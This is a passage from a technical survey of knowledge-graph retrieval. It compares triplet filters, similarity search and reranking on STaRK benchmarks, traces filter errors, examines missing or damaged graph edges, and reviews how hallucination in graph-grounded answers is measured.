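On average, the two branches are about equally good and each adds about nine points to the other, but no single dataset shows this pattern. On Amazon, the graph adds nothing to a reranked text search. On MAG, it adds 17 points, and the text branch adds almost nothing to the graph. Prime is the only dataset where combining both branches clearly helps, with a gain of 11 to 12 points over either one alone. These gains are close to the rough estimates for AF-Retriever, even though the systems use different models and only one involved training.

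The filter's contribution depends on what the system already has. Adding the graph branch to text search alone gains 17.5 points on average, and adding the reranker then gains another 12.9. In the opposite order, the reranker adds 20.9 points and the graph branch only 9.5. Their contributions overlap because the reranker also receives relation data, with up to ten neighbors per relation type for each candidate, so it can often reject a product of the wrong brand without a filter.

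The reranker can pick the right answer only if it is among the candidates. With text search alone, the first 50 candidates contain 80% of the right answers on MAG and 76% on Prime. With both branches, they contain 96% and 93%. On Amazon, the share rises only from 77% to 79%. The larger gains on MAG and Prime, the two relational datasets, are probably the main reason the filter still helps there after reranking.

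The reranker may slightly favor the full system because Tao and colleagues trained it on examples from merged lists. The results also come from a single training run. But a gain of 12 or 17 points on more than 2,600 questions is too large to be explained by either problem.

Other work on product search fits the Amazon result. *Comparative Analysis of Neural Retriever-Reranker Pipelines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested embedding search with rerankers on the same dataset and found that reranking helped in every configuration. Specialized rerankers also did better than general-purpose language models.

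Filtering can improve retrieval much more than reranking when the question's conditions are hard to recover from the text. *AMAQA* (2025) presents a dataset of questions about social media messages, with conditions on the messages' metadata. When a language model turned these conditions into a filter, the mean reciprocal rank over the first five results rose from about 0.12 to 0.68, a much larger gain than reranking gave. These filters check message attributes and don't follow edges in a graph, so the study is stronger evidence for filtering in general than for filtering with triplets.

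### Training and the choice of text retriever

Tao and colleagues also replaced mFAR with plain Qwen3 embeddings, which is the closest their tests come to pure embedding retrieval. Without a reranker, Hit@1 was:

| | Amazon | MAG | Prime | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 embeddings alone | 44.6 | 32.6 | 12.4 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3 embeddings and graph | 46.1 | 80.4 | 56.6 | 61.0 |
| mFAR alone | 58.7 | 53.0 | 39.0 | 50.2 |
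| mFAR and graph | 60.5 | 80.7 | 62.0 | 67.7 |

The graph branch adds 31 points to the embeddings but only 17.5 to mFAR, so the filter's apparent value again depends on the baseline. On MAG, however, the choice of text retriever makes little difference to the results once the graph is used.

In the full system, further training of the planner made only a small difference. Average Hit@1 after reranking was 79.1% when the planner was trained only on the 500 example plans, and reinforcement learning raised it to 80.6%. The 27B model that wrote the examples scored 79.6% as planner, so a large model with detailed instructions can do almost as well as the trained small one. The small model could not write usable plans without any training. The text branch and the reranker were trained in all these tests, so the results do not show how GRASP would perform with no training.

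Reinforcement learning had its greatest effect on Prime, where Hit@1 without the reranker rose from 50.4% to 62.0%. The share of plans that follow two or more edges grew from 35% to 54%, and failed plans fell from 6.9% to 1.4%. Tao and colleagues attribute about nine points of the gain to better plans at each length and three to the shift toward longer plans.

On Amazon, the share of the planner's plans with no edges rose from 35% to 54%, so on most questions the "graph" branch became a second similarity search. Overall accuracy barely changed. The planner's reward was based on measured gains, and following edges rarely produced any on this dataset.

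### Ranking by what the graph leaves out

Once a filter has checked some of a question's conditions, the similarity ranking no longer needs to account for them. Tao and colleagues tested this by ranking the filtered candidates against the whole question instead of the relevance text.

Removing the reranker lowered Hit@1 on MAG from 80.7% to 71.9% but did not change it on Amazon or Prime. Many MAG questions name an author or a cited paper and then describe a topic. Because an author may have written hundreds of papers, the filter leaves many candidates, which must then be ranked by topic. The author's name only adds noise to this ranking, since every remaining candidate already has the required edge. On Amazon, more than half of the plans have no edges, so searching with the relevance text is much the same as searching with the full question.

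With the reranker, the difference on MAG shrank to 0.3 points. Ranking by the remaining part of the question is therefore mainly useful for a system that has no reranker or can rerank only a few candidates. AF-Retriever and 4StepFocus rank filtered candidates by the full question, so they may lose some accuracy at this stage.

### Time and tokens

Boer and colleagues timed AF-Retriever on a 64-core server, with the language model running on a fast commercial service. The mean number of seconds per question in the slowest setting was:

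| Step | Prime | MAG | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer type | 0.67 | – | – |
| Write the Cypher query | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Find nodes for the names | 0.29 | 3.26 | 4.51 |
| Intersect the candidate sets | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Rank the filtered candidates | 0.08 | 4.01 | 3.88 |
| Search the unfiltered candidates | 0.06 | 2.70 | 4.13 |
| Rerank in pairs | 49.62 | 31.83 | 27.84 |
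| Total | 51.90 | 42.97 | 41.30 |

A few very slow questions raise these means. The median totals are 45 seconds on Prime, 39 on MAG and 27 on Amazon.

The steps that only the filter needs, from writing the query to ranking the filtered candidates, take about 1.6 seconds on Prime and 8 to 9 seconds on the two larger graphs. Comparing embeddings takes most of that time on the larger graphs. On MAG, the program spent longer ranking the filtered papers than searching all of them, even though filtering left fewer candidates to rank. This is probably due to how the program was implemented.

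Titiya, Khoja and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAGE*, based on counts of operations in each method's description, that intersecting sets of nodes adds significant overhead to systems such as 4StepFocus. In Boer and colleagues' measurements, the intersections took less than a quarter of a second on average, though the slowest took almost eight seconds. *SAGE* also counts two language model calls for 4StepFocus, treating the scoring of up to 20 candidates as one call.

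The reranker dominates the cost, and the three methods that AF-Retriever offers differ widely. These results are for GPT OSS 120B on the validation samples, in the order Prime / MAG / Amazon:

| Reranker | Hit@1 (%) | Input tokens (thousands) | Mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, calls in parallel | 41.1 / 55.3 / 48.1 | 52 / 24 / 25 | 3.1 / 1.7 / 1.8 |
| Listwise | 47.8 / 83.1 / 47.4 | 35 / 17 / 21 | 4.3 / 2.8 / 2.2 |
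| Pairwise | 49.1 / 71.8 / 60.4 | 276 / 125 / 137 | 49.6 / 31.8 / 27.8 |

On Prime, listwise reranking comes within about three correct answers of the pairwise method while using an eighth of the input tokens. On MAG, it uses fewer tokens and is more accurate. The pairwise method's extra token use clearly improved results only on Amazon. Pointwise reranking, the method in 4StepFocus, lowered Hit@1 on MAG from 60.9% before reranking. The choice of reranking method makes a difference of up to 28 points on MAG, more than the filter's estimated contribution there.

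GRASP takes 2.47 seconds per question on average, with its models running on Tao and colleagues' own server. Extracting the entities takes 0.25 seconds, finding their nodes 0.46, writing the plan 0.53, running it 0.12 and reranking 1.12. The text branch runs in parallel with the graph branch, so it adds no delay. Reranking 20 candidates instead of 50 cuts the total to 1.72 seconds and lowers average Hit@1 by only half a point.

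Tao and colleagues describe GRASP as about 15 times faster than AF-Retriever, which they list at 36.4 seconds. That figure equals the average time of AF-Retriever's pairwise reranker across the three datasets, so it seems to leave out the other steps. Including those steps raises the average to about 45 seconds and makes GRASP about 18 times faster. GRASP is four to five times faster than AF-Retriever's fastest setting, which averages 6 to 15 seconds depending on the dataset. All these ratios are approximate because the hardware differed.

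### Does the order of filtering and similarity search matter?

None of these experiments changes whether the filter runs before or after the similarity search. A direct test would compare the two orders while keeping the triplets, graph, embeddings and reranker fixed. No published study of triplet filtering appears to have done this.

On Prime and MAG, AF-Retriever's scores show that filtering before ranking is better than filtering the first 20 results of a similarity search. A filter applied to those 20 results could remove candidates but not add any, so Hit@20 could not exceed the 48.9% on Prime and 68.3% on MAG that similarity search achieves alone. Filtering first and then ranking reached 52.4% and 80.6%. Filtering a longer list would narrow the gap. On Amazon, filtering first reached only 28.1%, but that score reflects errors in the filter, many of which would also remove right answers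 from a list produced by similarity search.

Database research addresses the order of filtering and search more directly, though with filter conditions that are known to be correct. Iff and colleagues describe filtering first as most efficient when few items pass the filter, and filtering afterwards as most efficient when most do. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* reports that when most items passed, pgvector, which filters afterwards, was as fast as or slightly faster than a system that filters first. But it compared two different programs, so the order was not the only difference between them. *TigerVector* (2025), which adds vector search to a graph database, filters first partly to avoid the short result lists that filtering afterwards can produce. For narrow triplets such as "associated with PNPLA8", this research favors filtering first.

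Several graph-based systems filter after retrieval and also use a different kind of filter. *Empowering GraphRAG with Knowledge Filtering and Integration* (Guo, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) presents GraphRAG-FI, which removes unhelpful facts that another system has already fetched from a knowledge graph. The researchers had found that adding graph facts made a language model's answer worse on 16.9% of questions, and that accuracy fell when too many paths (chains of triplets) were retrieved.

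GraphRAG-FI filters paths in two stages. It first drops those with low attention scores, which indicate how much weight the language model gives each part of its input. A language model then picks the best of the rest. Paths that pass only the first stage stay in the prompt under a separate heading, as additional information. A second component combines the resulting answers with those the model gives without the graph, keeping only answers in which the model has high confidence.

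Guo and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions about Freebase, a large general knowledge graph. Hit is the share of questions with a right answer in the output. F1 also penalizes wrong and missing answers. The results with RoG, one of three retrieval systems they tried, were:

| | WebQSP: Hit / F1 | CWQ: Hit / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoG, no filter | 86.7 / 70.8 | 61.9 / 55.0 |
| Similarity filter | 85.5 / 69.4 | 61.6 / 54.4 |
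| Two-stage filter | 87.4 / 73.4 | 63.9 / 57.3 |
| Combination with the model's own answers | 89.0 / 71.9 | 64.3 / 55.2 |
| Both components | 89.3 / 73.9 | 64.8 / 55.1 |

The two-stage filter raised Hit for all three retrieval systems, by up to five points. Filtering by embedding similarity lowered every score. This suggests that similarity should not be used to prune paths already found in the graph, because a path may be necessary for the answer without resembling the question. On CWQ, the full system's F1 was about two points lower than with the filter alone, so the model seems to have added wrong answers of its own along with right ones.

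These results show that removing noise after retrieval can help. They do not compare filtering before retrieval with filtering after it, because no version of the system used the same filter before retrieval. *AGRAG* (2025) similarly selects triplets by embedding similarity, then uses a language model to discard the irrelevant ones.

*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) describes a system that uses both orders. It normally starts from an entity in the question and follows the graph. If it finds no reliable entity, it first fetches passages by similarity, then explores the graph from the entities in them. Because the second order is used only for questions on which entity linking has failed, a difference in accuracy between the two would be weak evidence about the effect of the order.

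Titiya and colleagues come closest to showing what happens when similarity search runs first on STaRK. They took the results of a search that combines embeddings with keywords, added every direct neighbor in the graph, and kept the neighbors most similar to the question. Recall@20 on the synthetic questions rose from 51.5% to 53.8% on Amazon and from 51.5% to 52.9% on MAG, but fell from 39.1% to 38.4% on Prime. When a language model instead planned the search, alternating between similarity search and Cypher queries for specific relations, recall before adding neighbors was 54.1% on Amazon, 66.4% on MAG and 58.4% on Prime. The second method also interprets the question and checks particular relations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order. Much of the method's advantage on MAG and Prime may come from interpreting the question.

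## Error tracing: how the filter loses correct answers

AF-Retriever's filter removes many right answers, but the component-removal scores do not show at which step. Boer and colleagues followed the losses through the pipeline on a tenth of the validation questions, in most detail for Prime. Their percentages fit samples of 224 questions for Prime, 266 for MAG and 154 for Amazon, which gives these counts:

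| Questions remaining | Prime | MAG | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 224 | 266 | 154 |
| Query has a usable triplet and a constant | 197 | 226 | 100 |
| Filter returns at least one candidate | 185 | 226 | 96 |
| Right answer in the filter's top 20 | 120 | 218 | 48 |

On Prime, 27 questions (12%) never reach the graph. Either the language model wrote no valid triplet, or none of its triplets contained a constant from which the search could start. This is not always a mistake, because many Amazon questions involve no relation. About a third of the Amazon sample stops at this step.

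Another 12 Prime queries return nothing. That is 5.4% of the whole sample, or 6.1% of the 197 usable queries. (The paper's text presents 5.4% as a share of the usable queries, but the counts in its appendix rule this out.)

These failures do limited damage because the program can detect them and fill all 20 places by similarity search. The largest loss comes from the 65 Prime questions where the filter returns candidates but none of its top 20 is right, a failure the program cannot detect.

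Ranking caused at least seven of those 65 failures. On the 185 questions with candidates, the filter kept an average of 68.4% of each question's right answers. For an average that high, at least 127 questions must have had a right answer among the candidates, but only 120 had one in the top 20. The filter therefore removed every right answer on at most 58 questions.

Boer and colleagues report a "specificity" of 7.4% alongside this recall, but the figure is precision, the share of candidates that are correct. Specificity normally means the share of wrong items that a test rejects. If the filter's specificity were 7.4%, it would let through about 120,000 of Prime's 129,000 entities. The appendix lists a precision of 7.0% for the same setting, averaged over all 197 usable queries. Counting the 12 empty results as zero lowers the 7.4% to 7.0%.

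A precision of 7.4% is also less bad than it sounds. Prime questions have 2.6 right answers on average, and the program widens its search until it has 20 candidates, so even a list with every right answer on it would have a precision of only about 13%.

### Checking the queries by hand

A program can check a query's syntax but not whether the query means the same as the question. Boer and colleagues therefore read 50 queries per dataset, each with at least one triplet and one constant. They give one set of results, in their discussion of Prime, with 78% of queries correct, 12% too unspecific and 8% wrong. The remaining 2%, or one query, has no rating. With so few queries, the true share of correct ones could be from about 65% to 87%.

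A query that is too broad does not lose the right answer. In one example, the user asks for the childhood condition associated with the APOA1 gene that causes an enlarged liver and spleen, swollen lymph nodes and several other symptoms, but the query includes only the link to the gene. The right disease passes the filter along with every other disease linked to APOA1, and the later steps have to use the symptoms to tell them apart.

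A wrong query can filter out the correct answer. One Amazon user wants a compact running belt to replace the Sporteer Kinetic K1. The language model translated this into a query for a product that customers also buy with the K1, but people have little reason to buy a product together with its replacement. The query also requires the size to be exactly "compact" and the construction to be exactly "good".

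Even a query that Boer and colleagues rated correct can be too strict. A user asks for a drug that targets the DPYD gene, works well with rosiglitazone and has protein binding "around 52%", but the query requires a value of exactly 52. If the graph stores this attribute as a number, the filter would remove a drug with a value of 51.

Mistranslation explains only part of the loss. The check found 8% of queries wrong (about 19% at the upper end of the margin of error), but the filter loses 32% of the right answers on questions where it returns something. Missing edges cannot explain the rest, because Wu and colleagues built STaRK's synthetic questions from edges in the graph. The likely causes are names matched to the wrong nodes, plausible edge types that differ from the graph's, and conditions stricter than the user meant. Boer and colleagues did not count these separately.

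### Filtering and similarity search fail on different questions

AF-Retriever limits the damage by merging the filtered candidates with results from an ordinary similarity search. The table gives Hit@20 in percent:

| | Prime | MAG | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then similarity ranking | 53.6 | 82.0 | 31.2 |
| Similarity search alone | 46.4 | 72.6 | 74.7 |
| Either one, if failures were independent | 75.1 | 95.0 | 82.6 |
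| Merged list | 71.9 | 95.9 | 75.3 |

If the two searches failed independently on Prime, both would fail on $0.464\times0.536\approx0.249$ of the questions, and at least one would succeed on 75.1%. The merged list reaches 71.9%, about seven questions fewer. This gap could arise even if the failures were independent, because the merged list has room for at most 13 filtered candidates and similarity search supplies only the remaining places. A right answer in 15th place on either full list can therefore be left out.

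The filter's own top 20 contained no correct answer for 104 questions. At least 41 of the merged list's 161 successes came from these questions, a rescue rate of at least 39%. The 104 include questions for which the filter returned nothing and similarity search filled the whole list.

On Amazon, the merged list contains a right answer for only one more question than similarity search alone. The filter finds a right answer for 48 questions, but its candidates also push out products that similarity search would have supplied.

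### Colors and ambiguous names

4StepFocus matches each color to a single node, so a filter for "green" drops "light green" products. Boer and colleagues did not count how many questions mention a color, so the share of such errors is unknown.

AF-Retriever's remedy, accepting up to 100 matches for each name, should help with both near-identical colors and ambiguous names like "J. Smith". Its effect on the validation samples was:

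| Best match only → up to 100 matches | Prime | MAG | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with any filtered candidate | 124 → 185 | 222 → 226 | 66 → 96 |
| Average recall of the filter (%) | 48.6 → 64.3 | 92.9 → 96.8 | 35.3 → 44.3 |
| Average precision of the filter (%) | 24.8 → 7.0 | 30.4 → 8.8 | 5.7 → 3.8 |
| Right answer in the filter's top 20 | 89 → 120 | 208 → 218 | 40 → 48 |
| Right answer in the merged list | 155 → 161 | 255 → 255 | 120 → 116 |

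(Recall and precision here are averages over all usable queries, with empty results counted as zero.)

The remedy improves the filter's own results. On Prime, 31 more questions have a correct answer in the filter's top 20, but the merged list gains only six, probably because similarity search was already finding most of the others. On Amazon, the filter also recovers more correct products, as one would expect if "light green" items were getting through, but the merged list loses four questions because the extra candidates displace better ones.

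### Categories that people assign differently

Some edges record a judgment that another person might have made differently. For example, a paper on stress in magnets could belong to several fields of study, and the graph may not link it to the one a user names. Filtering on that field then removes the paper even though it fits the request.

This probably explains why hiding the type "field of study" from the language model helped so much on MAG. The model could no longer write a triplet about the field, which reduced the filtering and left the topic to the ranking steps. The change gained 21 questions in Hit@20, one of the clearest improvements in the analysis.

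Boer and colleagues expected the same on Amazon, where each product has one category but could reasonably have several. The paper's text describes a slight loss from hiding "category", but its table shows a gain from 75.3% to 77.9%. The difference is four questions, so it would be weak evidence either way.

### Wrong node and edge types

The language model also has to choose types from the graph's list. Choosing the wrong answer type is the most damaging error because it can exclude every right answer. GPT OSS 120B made this error in 2.2% of its Prime queries, and Mistral Small 3.2, the worst of the eight models tested, made it in 7.6%. The models most often confused diseases with effects or phenotypes (observable traits), and biological processes with pathways. Hypotonia, for example, is a symptom but can sound like a disease.

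For the other types, Boer and colleagues compared four levels of strictness. Hit@20 in percent was:

| Types the filter enforces | Prime | MAG | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 69.2 | 86.1 | 74.0 |
| Edge types only | 70.5 | 95.9 | 76.0 |
| Node types only | 71.9 | 95.9 | 75.3 |
| Both | 70.1 | 95.9 | 75.3 |

On MAG, either check alone prevents a loss of 26 questions. MAG has only four node types and four edge types, and the node types often imply the edge type. For example, the only relation between an author and an institution is affiliation.

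Prime has 18 edge types, several of which can connect the same two kinds of node, so the model has more chances to pick the wrong type. That may be why ignoring edge types helped there, but the results for all four settings on Prime differ by at most six questions.

Flexible matching is a middle course between exact matching and no matching. *Don't Worry About Quality* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents CS-RAG, in which a language model turns the question into triplets and lists several wordings for each relation, such as "nominated for" and "up for". The program keeps the edges whose relations best match any of these wordings. On 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining Wikipedia passages, removing this step lowered F1 by 3.4 to 4.2 points, depending on which model built the graph. A graph that a language model extracts from text has no fixed list of relations, so flexible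 matching is probably more useful there than on Prime.

### What happens when edges are missing

STaRK cannot show the effect of gaps in the graph, so other researchers delete edges themselves. The choice of edges matters because tests that delete at random consist mostly of questions whose evidence is still complete. *CBR-iKB* (2022) reports that dropping half of all triplets at random affected only 15% of the questions.

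Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, deleted the edge that directly states the answer and kept enough other edges to infer it. They used a program to find rules that usually hold in a graph. For example, if one man is a child's father and another is the child's uncle, the two are often brothers, though the uncle may instead be the mother's brother. They then deleted the "brother" edge, kept the other two, and had GPT-4 write a question about the missing fact. As a check, they gave GPT-4o the remaining edges and the rule, and it answered 90% to 94% of the questions correctly.

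The resulting benchmark, BRINK, replaces names with random numbers so that a language model can't answer from memory. Most of the systems did noticeably worse on the incomplete graphs. Under a lenient scoring method, F1 fell from 44.0% to 33.2% for RoG, which trains on similar questions, and from 30.2% to 18.6% for PoG, an untrained system that explores the graph step by step. About 70% of the failures occurred because the system never retrieved the alternative path. In the rest, it retrieved the path but still answered wrongly.

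When a question has several right answers, the average score may barely change even if a system loses one of them. GoG, which fills gaps in a graph with a language model's knowledge, gave at least one right answer to 60% of questions about a complete family graph and 58% after edges were deleted. Among the questions it got right, the share of responses that included the answer whose edge was deleted fell from 96% to 28%.

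G-Retriever, which selects parts of the graph by textual similarity, was barely affected because the deleted edge had little influence on what it retrieved. Its scores were also low on complete graphs, so this result is weak evidence in favor of similarity search.

None of these systems is a triplet filter like 4StepFocus, and a strict filter would probably do worse. Such a filter looks up exactly the edges in the query, so if the model writes "brother of" and that edge is missing from the graph, the filter loses the correct answer even though the father and uncle edges remain. It would find the answer only if the model happened to write the longer path through those two edges.

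*MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested how the position of a missing edge affects performance. The study used 1,050 questions, each with a small graph of supporting facts, and removed up to 30% of the edges in different ways. All 13 systems did worst when the missing edges were at or near the answer, where F1 fell by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Random removal lowered F1 by 1.9 to 12.1 points. Removing edges that were around the entity named in the question but didn't touch the answer lowered F1 by at most 4.2 points and sometimes raised it, apparently by removing distractions.

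Losing an early fact harms a strict triplet filter more than that last result suggests. Many of the systems tested receive the remaining facts together and can skip a gap near the start, but a triplet filter has to connect the constant to the answer. On a two-step question, losing the first edge is therefore as bad as losing the second.

Deliberate deletions may also differ from the gaps in real graphs. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Debate over Mixed-knowledge* that random deletion doesn't capture how irregular real gaps are, and they instead built a dataset from real updates to knowledge. A graph probably has more gaps for new or obscure entities, and a language model is also less likely to answer questions about those entities correctly.

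### Predicting missing edges or returning to the text

One remedy is to predict the missing edge. *Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) describes XoG, which starts from an entity and considers both its recorded relations and those common among entities of its type. Suppose the question is who is married to the Prince of Wales, and the graph has no "spouse" edge for him. XoG can still propose "spouse", because many other people in the graph have that relation. A model trained on the graph's existing triplets then scores every entity as a possible spouse, and a language model chooses among the most likely.

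On complete graphs, XoG and PoG had fairly similar scores. On incomplete ones, including BRINK's Wikidata graph, XoG consistently did better than comparable methods without question-answering training, which suggests that prediction recovers part of the loss. El Khatib and Difallah also deleted edges for two older question sets, WebQSP and CWQ, but models can often answer those questions without a graph. Without one, GPT-5.5 answered 79.1% of the WebQSP questions and 74.0% of the CWQ questions correctly.

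Predicted edges weaken traceability because an answer can depend on a fact that nobody recorded. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from accuracy. It counts how many added edges match the deleted ones and how many have no supporting passage. A developer who wants a reliable record would at least have to label predicted edges.

CS-RAG returns to the text instead. After each lookup, it converts the candidates' relevance scores into probabilities $p_c$ that add up to 1, and computes an effective number of candidates:

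$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}$$

Two equally good candidates give a value of 2, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.2. If the value is above a set threshold, or there are no candidates, the program retrieves passages for that triplet by similarity instead of using the result in the next step. Removing this check and the fallback lowered F1 on HotpotQA from 69.8% to 64.7%, and from 68.0% to 60.2% with a graph built by a weaker model, so the fallback matters more when the graph is worse. Ma and colleagues also deleted 10% to 50% of the connecting edges near the entities in each question. CS-RAG's F1 stayed nearly level, while the competing systems declined.

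The check measures how clearly one candidate stands out, not whether it is correct. If a missing edge leaves a single wrong candidate, the effective number is 1 and the candidate passes. AF-Retriever handles this case better because it reserves places for unfiltered candidates, which does not depend on detecting the error.

Ma and colleagues' results for different thresholds show that relying more on the graph can lower accuracy. On MuSiQue, a harder set of multi-step questions, the system accepted the graph's result for 26% of the steps with a strict threshold, and F1 was 47.9%. With a loose threshold, it accepted the graph's result for 81% of the steps, and F1 dropped to 35.2%. But the loose threshold cut the time per question from 8.8 seconds to 3.3, and the amount of text given to the language model by about two-thirds.

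## Experiments that measure hallucination in the answers

Both triplet-filter papers give hallucination as a reason for their work, but neither measures it. The 4StepFocus abstract opens by saying that even fine-tuned language models tend to hallucinate, and the AF-Retriever introduction lists fabricated content among the weaknesses that retrieval should reduce. However, Boer and colleagues score only ranked lists, which contain no written claims to check or refusals to count. The evidence therefore has to come from other systems, all of which differ from a triplet filter in some way.

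### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A one-word answer is usually right or wrong, but a paragraph can mix true and false claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. They then measured the share that a chosen source supports. For an answer $y$ with atomic facts $A_y$ and a source $C$, the score is

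$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C]$$

For a response $y$, $f(y)$ is the fraction of its facts that the source supports. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. Abstentions don't count, so a model can raise its score by declining prompts it would probably get wrong. The original study had models write biographies and checked the facts against Wikipedia.

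An answer with ten claims, eight of them supported, scores 0.8, while a cautious answer with only two claims, both supported, scores 1. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures precision and ignores what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise it by writing less.

An unsupported claim is also not always false. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, a system with web search. Thirteen contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia, and seven were missing from pages that would probably have mentioned them if they were true. Five were subjective, and three were annotators' mistakes. An automatic version of the score, in which a language model splits answers into claims and checks them, estimated a model's overall score with an error rate below 2%. Errors on individual claims can be more common, but they partly cancel out in the overall score.

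SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) also splits an answer into facts. As *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, a language model then runs web searches for each fact and judges whether the results support it. Support can come from anywhere on the web, so SAFE tends to give higher scores than a check against Wikipedia. According to *MAD-Fact* (2025), SAFE agreed with human crowdworkers 72% of the time and was right in 76% of 100 sampled disagreements. If that sample is typical, SAFE was wrong on at least $0.28\times0.24\approx7\%$ of the facts.

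The source used to check claims can change how methods compare. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) rechecked claims from biographies against each person's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about 20 points for methods that write long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. Two of the paper's authors also labeled 300 extracted claims by hand, and both judged that 24 were not claims. A difference of a few points between two systems is therefore weak evidence, especially if one writes longer answers.

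### Open-ended questions over DBpedia

In *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, Sui, He and colleagues (2025) applied both scores to answers that draw on a knowledge graph. Their benchmark, OKGQA, has 850 questions that need paragraph-long answers, such as why Nixon chose to resign in 1974. A language model wrote the questions from templates. The facts come from DBpedia, a large graph that volunteers extract from Wikipedia.

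For each question, a program collects all triplets within two edges of the entities that the question names. This produces about 8,200 edges on average, which the program prunes to about 150 by how closely they connect to those entities. An embedding model then ranks the remaining nodes and edges by similarity to the question. The top $k$ receive "prizes" from $k$ down to 1, and the rest receive nothing. Sui and colleagues tested three ways of choosing what the language model reads:

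- **Triplets:** the individual triplets with the highest total prize.
- **Paths:** chains that start at high-prize nodes and grow one edge at a time, with a cost for each edge.
- **Subgraph:** the connected piece of the graph with the highest total prize after subtracting the cost of its edges.

The two-edge limit is a loose graph filter applied before the similarity search. But no step turns the question into conditions and checks triplets against them, so a triplet can pass just by being within two edges of Nixon. All three versions also use the same limit. The experiment therefore tests whether graph facts reduce hallucination, but it can't show whether filtering before the search is better than filtering after it.

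The table gives the percentage of supported facts. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. IRCoT alternates between reasoning and fetching paragraphs from Wikipedia.

| What the model receives | GPT-4o: FActScore | GPT-4o: SAFE | GPT-4o mini: FActScore | GPT-4o mini: SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 55.3 | 82.5 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| Question and four sample answers | 57.5 | 83.4 | 52.3 | 81.6 |
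| Chain of thought, no retrieval | 54.3 | 80.1 | – | – |
| Wikipedia passages (IRCoT) | 69.5 | 87.4 | 65.7 | 84.7 |
| Graph triplets | 72.5 | 89.2 | 67.7 | 87.5 |
| Graph paths | 75.6 | 90.2 | 70.5 | 88.2 |
| Graph subgraph | 75.3 | 90.8 | 70.1 | 88.7 |

Facts from the graph cut GPT-4o's share of unsupported claims by almost half on both measures. The share fell from 44.7% to 24.4% with paths, as measured by FActScore, and from 17.5% to 9.2% with a subgraph, as measured by SAFE. Three smaller open models improved by similar amounts. Reasoning without retrieval made the answers slightly less factual, and sampling several lines of reasoning and choosing the most consistent answer lowered GPT-4o's FActScore a little further, to 53.2%.

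The row for Wikipedia passages is the most useful one for comparing graphs with text. Retrieving passages raised GPT-4o's FActScore by 14 points, compared with 20 for the best graph version, so text retrieval achieved about 70% of that gain. The graph versions' advantage of 3 to 6 points can't be attributed to the graph alone, because IRCoT also includes chain of thought, which slightly lowered the score when used by itself. When Sui and colleagues added chain of thought and repeated sampling to the graph versions, GPT-4o scored between 71.5% and 75.4%, which is 2 to 6 points above IRCoT. IRCoT is also more elaborate than pure embedding retrieval, so the table has no row for the baseline that a triplet filter would replace.

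Checking answers against Wikipedia favors both kinds of retrieval. DBpedia's facts come from Wikipedia, so a model that copies a triplet into its answer will usually get credit for a supported fact. SAFE is less closely tied to Wikipedia, and it ranks the conditions in nearly the same order.

The graph versions might also have scored higher because the model made fewer claims. This is probably not the main explanation, since GPT-4o mini rated GPT-4o's answers as more comprehensive with graph facts (70% to 77%) than without retrieval (65%). GPT-4o mini graded all the answers, including its own. Sui and colleagues report that its scores correlated strongly with human ratings and that using other models as the judge made little difference.

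### Damaged graphs

OKGQA-P is a version of the benchmark with deliberate errors in the graph. Sui and colleagues damaged a growing share of the edges in four ways:

- **Relation swapping** exchanges the relations of two edges.
- **Relation replacement** gives an edge a wrong relation.
- **Edge rewiring** connects an edge to a wrong entity.
- **Edge deletion** removes an edge.

Subgraphs were the most robust to damaged edges. Triplets and paths lost their advantage over chain of thought when about half of the edges were damaged. With relation replacement, the threshold was about 40%. The paper describes the replacement relations as similar in meaning but incorrect, although its formula picks the relation with the lowest plausibility score from a scoring model. Subtler errors might affect a language model's answers more, so the 40% threshold may not apply to them.

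The chain-of-thought baseline also makes the graph appear somewhat more robust than it was. It scored lower than plain prompting, and three points lower than prompting with four sample answers. Compared with either of those, the graph would have stopped helping at a lower level of damage.

A strict triplet filter would probably tolerate much less damage to the graph than the language model in OKGQA-P, which can disregard an odd triplet and rely on other facts or on its training. The filter has no such fallback, so if 40% of edges were missing at random, an answer that depends on two edges would pass only 36% of the time.

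### Answers restricted to nodes in the graph

*KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) studies a system closer to a triplet filter, because the graph limits the possible answers. The system starts from the entities named in the question, follows edges outward and selects a small, connected subgraph relevant to the question. Llama-4-Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, then reads the triplets and picks one or more nodes as the answer. The output format allows it to name only nodes in the subgraph or reply "unknown".

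As in 4StepFocus, the candidates are limited before the model chooses. However, the program doesn't translate the question into triplets, so a node can enter the subgraph without meeting the question's conditions.

Sawczyn and colleagues ran the system on WebQSP and CWQ, the two Freebase question sets from the filtering experiments, and on PUGG, a Polish set based on Wikidata. Each returned node and each abstention counts as one entry in the first three rows of this table. All figures are percentages for the test questions:

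| | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries that are wrong nodes | 46.2 | 55.1 | 62.9 |
| Entries that are correct nodes | 47.9 | 21.7 | 24.9 |
| Entries that are abstentions | 5.8 | 23.1 | 12.2 |
| Questions with a right answer in the subgraph | 63.0 | 39.9 | 47.7 |
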